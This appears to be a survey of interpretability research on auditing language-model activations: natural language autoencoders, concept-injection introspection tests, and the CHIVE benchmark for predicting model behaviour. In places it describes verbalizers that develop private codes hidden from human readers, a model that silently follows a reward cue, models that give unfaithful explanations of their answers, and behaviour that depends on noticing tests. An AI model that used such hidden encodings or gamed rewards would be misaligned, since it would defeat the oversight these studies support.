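The grounding of a claim is how much the reconstruction worsens when someone changes that claim to a false one. Dingeto, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used this measure to audit a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. For each claim $c$, a language model rewrote the description $z$ so that only $c$ changed, and the reconstructor turned both versions into vectors. The score and the grounding are

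$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - f}{1 - f}, \qquad \Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, $z_{\neg c}$ the altered description, and $f$ the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold.

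The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 4.2 per cent of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 per cent (about 32 claims) at 0.05 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds, because the reconstruction responds weakly even to things the activation does contain. A related test, run as a control on topics the activation certainly encoded, picked out the right topic only 28 per cent of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would still be only about 7.5 per cent. The audit also depends on careful editing. The first model Dingeto tried as an editor often also rewrote the words around a claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The model used for the final figures changed only the intended claim in 99.3 per cent of cases.

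The verbalizer gets details wrong partly because many of them are hardly present in the activation. A linear probe recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the gist. Dingeto also applied the model's own output layer to its activations for 316 false claims where the true value was a single token. The true value was among the 50 most likely tokens in 0.6 per cent of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1 per cent near the end of the network. A better verbalizer at the same layer therefore could not have recovered most of these details.

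The audit does not necessarily contradict an earlier result for an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, where replacing all the names, numbers and quotations together clearly harmed the reconstruction. Many details can each contribute too little to pass a threshold and still matter in total.

When the verbalizer was rewarded for grounded wording, the reward rose during training, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and restructured its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

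### True accounts against near-copies

Denamganaï used the reconstructor to choose between competing accounts of the same activation. The reconstructor converted each account into a vector, and the test selected the account whose vector was closer to the activation. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own description as the true account. The test used 40 conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

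The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with copies of itself in which one claim had been falsified. The second figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95 per cent interval of 47 to 73 includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This pattern is expected if training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation but not for distinguishing between different descriptions of the same activation.

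In one conversation, the description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. A false copy replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and changed nothing else. Edits like this increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim true, increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

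A false word adds little to the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction only slightly, and almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction already missed the activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees. At an exact right angle, a move of that size would increase the error by only about 0.06 degrees.

The result may understate how well the reconstructor works, because the experiment assumes that the verbalizer's description is true. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support most claims in a released NLA's descriptions for the same model. If a conversation was about patents, replacing "trademark" with "copyright" swaps one false claim for another, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either. There is also some sign that the reconstructor responds to meaning. When Denamganaï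 replaced single words mechanically, without ensuring that this made a claim false, the original won only 48 to 51 per cent of comparisons. The difference from 60.2 per cent is small, and the margins of error overlap.

All the false copies concerned the conversation, so someone with the transcript could have checked them. The experiment provides no evidence about claims that could be checked only against the activation, such as what the model intends.

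### Private codes

A false claim can also be grounded, because the reconstruction can depend on a word whose ordinary meaning is wrong. For example, a verbalizer may write "left" for right, and the reconstructor may have learned to decode "left" as right. Dingeto calls such wording a private code if only the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer can use it.

To look for codes, Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 stories generated from a template, so that the true content of the activations would be known exactly. In one version, each story has five variable parts. The name, place and object come before the position where the NLA reads the activation. The activity and the ending come after that position, so the activation cannot contain them.

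Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard NLA training. The table shows a description that reconstructed its activation with a score of 0.94.

| Part of the story | True value | Verbalizer's word | Fall in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
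| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly on the true one. "Paint" matters most, although the story had not yet reached the activity. The word gives the reconstructor some information about the activation, but not that anyone painted.

Dingeto exposed the code by training a second reconstructor, which had never received this verbalizer's output, and repeating the audit with it. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded words fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. The result was nearly the same when the second reconstructor was trained on descriptions with different sentence patterns.

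These verbalizers developed the codes even though they began with supervised training on correct descriptions. This is probably because those descriptions covered the whole story, so the verbalizer learned to name an activity and an ending every time, even when the activation held no information about them. Reinforcement learning could then repurpose those uninformative words.

### Looking for hidden coding in released models

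For language models of ordinary size, researchers have mostly looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions. If the reconstructor relies on odd features of the wording, a paraphrase should ruin the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling the description's bullet points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French did little harm, and that the loss did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the description to two or three sentences did more damage, but both changes also removed information. The researchers still expect enough further training to eventually produce a hidden code.

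In Denamganaï's test, a language model from outside the NLA pair paraphrased the descriptions. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as a description of a different conversation would have, but 5 per cent of the paraphrases moved it more than 25 per cent as far, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest. The outside model came from the same Qwen family as the pair, so it may have shared some of the pair's wording patterns.

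Dingeto tried a wider range of changes:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Synonyms | 83% |
| Function words masked | 85% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

Denamganaï takes the damage from shuffling as a sign that the verbalizer and reconstructor share a convention about word order. That is possible, but English has word-order conventions too, so a person would also understand less of a shuffled paragraph.

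These findings are compatible with the private codes in the synthetic stories. Web pages differ in topic, genre and style, so a description that conveys the gist in plain English allows a good reconstruction, and single details add little. The synthetic stories all have the same gist and differ only in the variable words, so the pressure to improve reconstruction falls entirely on those words.

The rewriting tests also cannot detect a false code word that still works after rewording, such as "left" used to mean right. Detecting such a code requires an independent reconstructor, which the rewriting tests on released NLAs did not include. The tests are good evidence against hidden patterns in the phrasing, but weaker evidence against false words that help reconstruction. The invented names in the descriptions for Qwen3.6-27B may be a mild form of such a code, since they helped reconstruction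 but had no support in the text.

### Steering with an edited description

Researchers can also edit a description and use a reconstructor to change the target model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

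To test this, the researchers edited the description throughout. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edit}}) - AR(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

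Here $AR$ is the reconstructor and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some results were muddled, such as a line about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Steering can work even when single-word edits barely affect the reconstruction, because the formula scales the difference to a chosen fraction of the activation's length, however small the difference was. If an edit rotates a reconstruction of length 1 by 1.6 degrees, the difference has a length of about 0.028. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, steering enlarges it about 18 times.

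In the poem, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code and averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions. Steering with the average made odd answers much more common and was more effective than steering with a random vector. The edit mentioned no particular answer, so the vector must have affected something before the choice of a number.

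That is good evidence that the reconstructor can translate a change in meaning into a change the target model responds to, but weaker evidence that the original description was true. Šekrst and Geld offer a more modest reading, in which the edit itself supplies the new content. Steering with it may then work much like adding a line to the prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The altered state affects the choice, but it could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these could respond to the steering in the same way.

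Subtraction also removes most of what the two descriptions have in common. The description of the couplet included invented quotations, such as a request to fix a poem. These appeared in both versions, so their effects would largely cancel, and the steering would work about as well without them. A successful edit is therefore not evidence for the claims that the researchers left unchanged.

A useful control would be to steer with the difference between two hand-written sentences, one about a rabbit and one about a mouse. If that worked equally well, the verbalizer's description would have contributed nothing. *VERS* (2026), which edits NLA descriptions to stop reasoning models from needlessly checking their own work, acknowledges that it did not compare its edits with generic hand-written texts.

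Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a stricter test on the couplet, replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In the experiment with rewards, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through the public version of the model.

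### Injecting a concept and asking the model

Researchers who train a fact into a model cannot be sure that a particular activation represents it. Adding a vector to the activation largely removes that doubt, because they know what they added and when. They can then ask a translator, which may be the target model itself, to report what was added.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested at Anthropic whether Claude models could notice concepts injected into their activations. In one example, Lindsey computed a vector for "all caps" by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. The model was told that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and was asked whether it noticed any. When the vector was added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected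 it with loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before the vector had affected any text from which the model could have inferred the concept.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength, and other models did so less often. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that they may invent the other details in a successful report. For example, Opus 4.1 described the "all caps" thought as overly intense, which nobody could check.

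Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and does not get that information from text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as a state of its own before describing it. Suppose a researcher stimulates the model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that word is now the most likely. The answer would be accurate even though the model had not recognized the state. Asking whether the model notices anything unusual makes it harder to answer correctly without recognizing the state, but Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate such recognition.

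Another experiment shows that a report can depend on the model's internal state and still mislead. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intentions depended on its earlier activations, as a faithful account should, but Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

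Several groups have found similar abilities in models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect a concept that researchers injected earlier, even though the injection stops before the model answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts.

Models can detect a change in their internal state more easily than they can name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model and sorted the positive answers into correct, wrong and vague. They argue that the models detect an anomaly but cannot reliably identify the concept. Detection and naming also seem to use different internal mechanisms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, some features in the layers soon after the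 injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress other features that produce a default "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on separate, later layers.

### Anomaly detection or introspection

An injected vector makes the model's state unusual, so a model could answer correctly just by detecting that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

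Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also often reported an injection when the researchers had changed only the prompt. Given a choice between a prompt change, an activation change and no change, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. Llama tended to report an injection, while Qwen tended to report nothing. Singh and colleagues could not run the control on the Claude models from the original study. They conclude only that the original test cannot establish introspection, not that the open models are incapable of it.

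They found a simpler flaw in another test, where models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Classifiers that received only the initial embeddings of the input did as well as the models. Replacing the labels with ones unrelated to the input's meaning brought the models' accuracy close to that of always guessing the most common label. The test therefore did not show that the models used privileged information.

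Even if a model can read its own states better than outsiders can, the explanation may be ordinary. Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a language model, with suitable prompting or training, can access internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably infer from its behaviour. They judge that this happens for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. In one study they cite, models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

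Singh and colleagues object that such access would follow from the architecture, since everything a language model does involves computing with its activations. A model that judges the sentiment of a review computes the answer from its internal state, and nobody calls that introspection. In their stronger sense, introspection requires a representation about another representation. They compare this to a computer program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory, rather than merely use them. An alarm that goes off whenever an activation exceeds a certain length would also detect injections, without representing anything about the activation's content.

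Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the objection applies to a stronger notion than Lindsey's. Some evidence also suggests that the mechanism is not confined to artificial disturbances. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that, in models trained to report their own low-level internal signals, the components that detect anomalies also help to report signals that arise naturally. The paper makes no claim about privileged access, since testing for it would require comparing the model with a different one trained to predict the same reports.

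The content of a report matters more for fidelity than whether the process behind it counts as introspection. A model's report that "something is unusual" can be true and causally dependent on its internal state, but the same report would fit many different states. Detecting an anomaly also gives no reason to trust the model's account of an ordinary state, where there is no anomaly to detect.

### Injecting a concept and reading the NLA

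An NLA reads the altered activation directly, so the target model does not need to detect the change. Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B while it processed ordinary web documents. They added each concept's vector at layer 12, let the model finish its computation, and gave the resulting activations to an NLA. A language model then judged whether the NLA's description was noticeably about the concept.

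The result depended on which layer the NLA read. The baseline NLA, trained on layer 24, mentioned the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. By layer 24 the network had processed the vector further, which may have left less of it in a form the verbalizer could use. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better, which is unsurprising because one of them is the layer where the concept was injected. Detection kept improving for most of training, unlike some of the same NLA's other abilities.

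The injected concept was absent from the document, so an NLA that mentioned it could not have been repeating the text. This is one of the clearer demonstrations that descriptions respond to the activation. The concept's absence may also explain why factuality training weakened the NLA's ability to mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same approach when they steered a released model's evaluation awareness. In all these tests, the researchers choose a vector they know how to make and a strength that has a visible effect. The states of an unaltered model may be fainter and have no convenient name.

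### Training the target model to be readable

If the details are missing from the activation or the verbalizer misstates them, a developer can turn to RECAP, Dingeto's method of training the target model together with linear classifiers. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\, \mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta), y\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, where $\theta$ is the target model's weights. The second is the error of the classifiers, with weights $\phi$, when they predict the chosen facts $y$ from the activation $h$. The number $w$ sets how much readability counts. The labels come from outside the model, which matters because when Dingeto instead trained the model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions, the model lost information that probes could previously read.

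In the synthetic stories, RECAP let newly trained probes read all the chosen facts and new NLAs state them correctly nearly every time. The private codes disappeared. The loss on ordinary prediction rose by only 0.001 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on real text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. A new probe scored a passage with the word above one without it 97 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent in the ordinary model. The method raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.010 nats per token, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 1 per cent. This increase was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats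 per token, which lowers that probability by 13 to 18 per cent.

The verbalizer gained only part of the benefit. When it named one of the 64 words, it was right 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with at most 6 per cent for the ordinary model, but it mentioned only 29 per cent of the words that were present. A probe that found the same share of words was right about 80 per cent of the time, so the information was available but the verbalizer did not express it. A larger reconstructor, a reward for true statements and several other changes did not eliminate this difference. Words that the reconstruction depended on were still often false.

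In one run with 512 words, the classifiers reached a low error by nearly always predicting "absent", since any given word is rare, and a new probe found nothing readable. Weighting the rare positive cases more heavily solved this. When training continued without the classifiers, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

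In an adversarial test, probes on the retrained model still caught most false claims selected to keep the reconstruction score high. The protection covered only the chosen words, and monitoring other words worked no better than in the ordinary model. Being able to read a fact from the model's activations also does not show that the model uses it. Altering the activation that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour, so a probe could confirm a claim about what the model stores even though the model's output depends on something else.

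## Predicting behaviour from a description

Kim and colleagues scored explanations of game-playing agents by whether predictions based on the explanations came true. Researchers can score explanations of a language model's behaviour in the same way, by giving a reader the explanation, changing the model's input, and checking whether the reader correctly predicts what the model does. An explanation that allows such predictions has counterfactual simulatability.

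### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Older tests often asked readers to predict the system's output on the same input the explanation covered, and many explanations give that output away. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to test free-form explanations on different inputs. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and the sandwich contains pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find there.

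For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. Readers used the explanation to infer how the model would answer each one, and set aside questions that the explanation did not settle. If $C$ is the set of settled questions, $h(x)$ the answer readers inferred and $o(x)$ the model's real answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = o(x)]$$

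Precision is the share of settled questions that readers got right. GPT-4's explanations scored 81 to 84 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50 per cent. Precision correlated at only about 0.01 with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against relying on such ratings.

Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have guessed the answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models make predictions both before and after they see the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the same comparison into a score:

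$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of its answer in one case helps predict its answer in a similar case, such as one about a patient who differs only in age. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, and measured the gain as the share of prediction errors the explanation removed, so an increase in accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent is a gain of 0.30. The models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 0.11 to 0.37. These explanations helped more than those by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained this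 by a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

### Finding behaviour that needs explaining

Most tests of this kind plant a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, so the researchers know the likely cause in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) wanted to test behaviour that nobody had planned. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that finds odd behaviour in a target model and identifies its cause. All four authors had worked on activation oracles and three of them on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

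The pipeline runs the target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time, and sets a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour in a single response. An agent running on the same model then carries out 10 to 15 experiments. Each time, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

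One investigation began with a script containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

When asked to explain the script, Gemma-3-27B described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning values from 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses (87 per cent), although the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With the names `upper` and `lower`, it appeared in about 57 per cent. Keeping the original names but adding a comment that explained what the parameters do only reduced the error rate to 73 per cent. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the function as one that returns numbers between a minimum and a maximum.

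Because the agent's explanations can be wrong, Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes for scoring. They turn each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They drop claims in between to leave a margin for sampling noise. For example, the claim that renaming the parameters would matter is true, because renaming them changed the error rate by 83 points. A claim that removing the surrounding script would matter would be false, because the error rate only rose from 87 to 93 per cent. False claims are hard to spot at a glance, since each describes an edit that the investigating agent chose to test.

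Three filters then remove claims with vague mechanisms, edits that change several things at once, or results that a second attempt fails to reproduce, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### No gain from reading the activations

Claude Opus 4.8 had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the claim and the transcript of the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also use one tool for reading the target model's activations, up to five times per claim. With an activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about it. With an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, it chose up to 32 positions per call. The NLA returned a description of the activation at each position, and the sparse autoencoder returned a list of the 15 most active features at each position. Claude could not edit the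 prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

The table gives results for the claims about Gemma, including repetitions with two other predicting models. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
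|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools gave no gain on Qwen3-8B either.

The researchers tried several ways to overturn this result, but none produced a gain. They varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, and every difference from the baseline was within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, the researchers gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so that it could not miss the right position. They also removed the filters, and repeated the test with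 Qwen3-8B writing out its reasoning before it answered.

### Both ends of the link, but not the link

The predictor did use the tools' output. For `randomNum`, the NLA's description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which Karvonen and colleagues report helped the predictor recognise that the names were the cause. In another case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streaming channel that the user hadn't named, and filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

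Each true claim links a cue in the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both, but the transcript usually showed them already. The predictor needed the connection between them. Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, searched the NLA's descriptions for explicit statements that the cue caused the behaviour, and found one for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6 per cent. Extending the search to every token in the transcripts raised the share to only 1.2 per cent.

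Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one supporting clue for 47 per cent of true claims, but also for 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-based predictions raised their score by only 0.001.

When a description didn't mention a link, the predictor tended to conclude that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. A predictor that treats an omission as evidence of no effect will do badly with any translator that omits most causes.

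These results are weaker than those on models with planted secrets. A secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the prompt. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so an accurate description of the cause looks much like a description of the prompt itself.

### Objections to the test

Anyone who can run the target model can answer CHIVE's questions by making the edits, so the test favours methods that study behaviour from outside. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the paper, one author calls CHIVE a fair test but not the strongest case for reading activations. The case would be stronger with a model that avoids causing harm only because it recognises that it is being tested, since researchers may be unable to build a scenario realistic enough for comparison. The author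 had still thought that the tools might help on CHIVE, and became less confident in them after seeing the results.

A reader of the forum post suggested that many of these behaviours may be simple correlations learned in training, with little processing for a tool to detect. In one example that fits this suggestion, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

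NLAs might also be better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this idea on four published NLA case studies, including the one in which a model answered an English message in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models named the NLA's suggested cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.

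### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims about its own. Each model received one of its own conversations and a yes-or-no question about whether a certain edit would change what it had done.

Both models improved on new investigations, including ones from simulated safety tests that were unlike the training conversations. They also became better at recognising whether a hint had changed their answer, a task that the training had not covered. In one version, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion on who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82 per cent of the cases where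 it was true and 9 per cent of those where it was false. The larger model also ranked cases better after training, but still rarely answered that its verdict would change.

On the new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only the transcripts, so they may have learned which kinds of edit tend to matter without any special access to their own states. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did.

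Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found the opposite on narrower tasks, including predicting the effect of removing a hint. A model generally learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it. On another task, describing directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, compatibility between internal formats accounts for part of this advantage. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on itself. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 64, but 74 when the researchers first aligned its internal format with the smaller model's. Compatibility can't explain the result with hints, because the models received only text in that task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that models may need more training before any such advantage appears across a broad range of behaviour.

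Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so labels collected beforehand can become outdated. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) regenerated the labels at every training step so that a fixed share agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70 per cent agreed, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60 per cent or less, they matched neither well. Outdated labels were probably not the main limit in CHIVE, because a version of the training that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged did no better.

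Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write out the causes of their behaviour. This would be more useful than answering yes or no, because it could reveal causes nobody had thought to ask about, but the results were mixed. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, while the smaller model's did not improve. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak predicting models but misled strong ones, which did better with the transcript alone. Mayne and colleagues' more favourable results came from yes-or-no decisions about short lists of features, which have fewer possible causes.

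### Was the model misled by a hint?

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on the narrower question of whether a hint had changed a model's answer. In each case, they gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. The test used 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Opus 4.8 read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled descriptions from other cases, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced the answer.

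Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then levelled off, although reconstruction kept improving. Supplying activations from more layers and earlier positions didn't help, and neither did rewarding true claims. In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar questions but asked whether the squares marked correct answers. Whether they did is a fact about the text, so a description can get it right without including anything about how the squares affect the model.

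### Missing from the activation or from the description

These failures may occur because the activations don't contain the causal information. An activation comes from a single run of the model on a single prompt. The model's response to a different prompt depends on its weights, and the model doesn't have to compute that response to answer the original prompt. If so, even a perfect translator of activations would fail, and researchers would have to study the weights or the circuits that connect one activation to the next. Bazzani and Mossing consider this possible for the hint test, since nothing they changed after the early rounds made a difference.

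The other reading is that the activation contains the information but the translator leaves it out. NLA training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and mentioning a cause may help little with that. An activation oracle may never have been trained on questions about causes.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) offers some support for the second reading. They gave three models, including Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and trained non-linear probes to predict from the activations whether a hint would change the answer. Before the model had written any of its reasoning, the probes predicted this with AUROC scores between 0.65 and 0.82. Probes on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, which read the reasoning itself. But the probes, unlike GPT-5 nano, had been trained on thousands of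 labelled examples. A probe could also succeed by detecting that a question was difficult, which a classifier trained on the text might do equally well.

The translator may also be reading the wrong positions or getting the wrong reward. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge personal conflicts when the user suggests that the author is in the wrong. They trained a small module to alter a model's activations to imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and filler such as line breaks and indentation, which an auditor might never inspect.

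Im and colleagues also compared training the module to match the model's output with training it to match the activations. In a DeepSeek model, matching the output reproduced 47.8 per cent of the suggestion's effect on the output, compared with 20.4 per cent for matching the activations. In a Gemma model, matching the activations could make the output less accurate than leaving the activations alone. A close reconstruction can therefore miss the parts of an activation that matter most for behaviour. This is a reason to try rewarding verbalizers for descriptions that preserve the model's output, though Im and colleagues did not train any.

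A direct way to separate the two readings would be to train two predictors on the same CHIVE claims, giving one only the transcripts and the other the activations as well. If the activations improved predictions on new investigations, they would contain causal information that the transcript-only predictor had missed and that current translators fail to report. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a version of this test, in which the existing tools are trained on their data. If the activations did not help, the result would be harder to interpret, because the predictor might have read the wrong layer or had too few examples. The first reading would gain support if a predictor with access to the model's weights or circuits succeeded where one with activations from every layer and position did not.

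## Use in audits of released models

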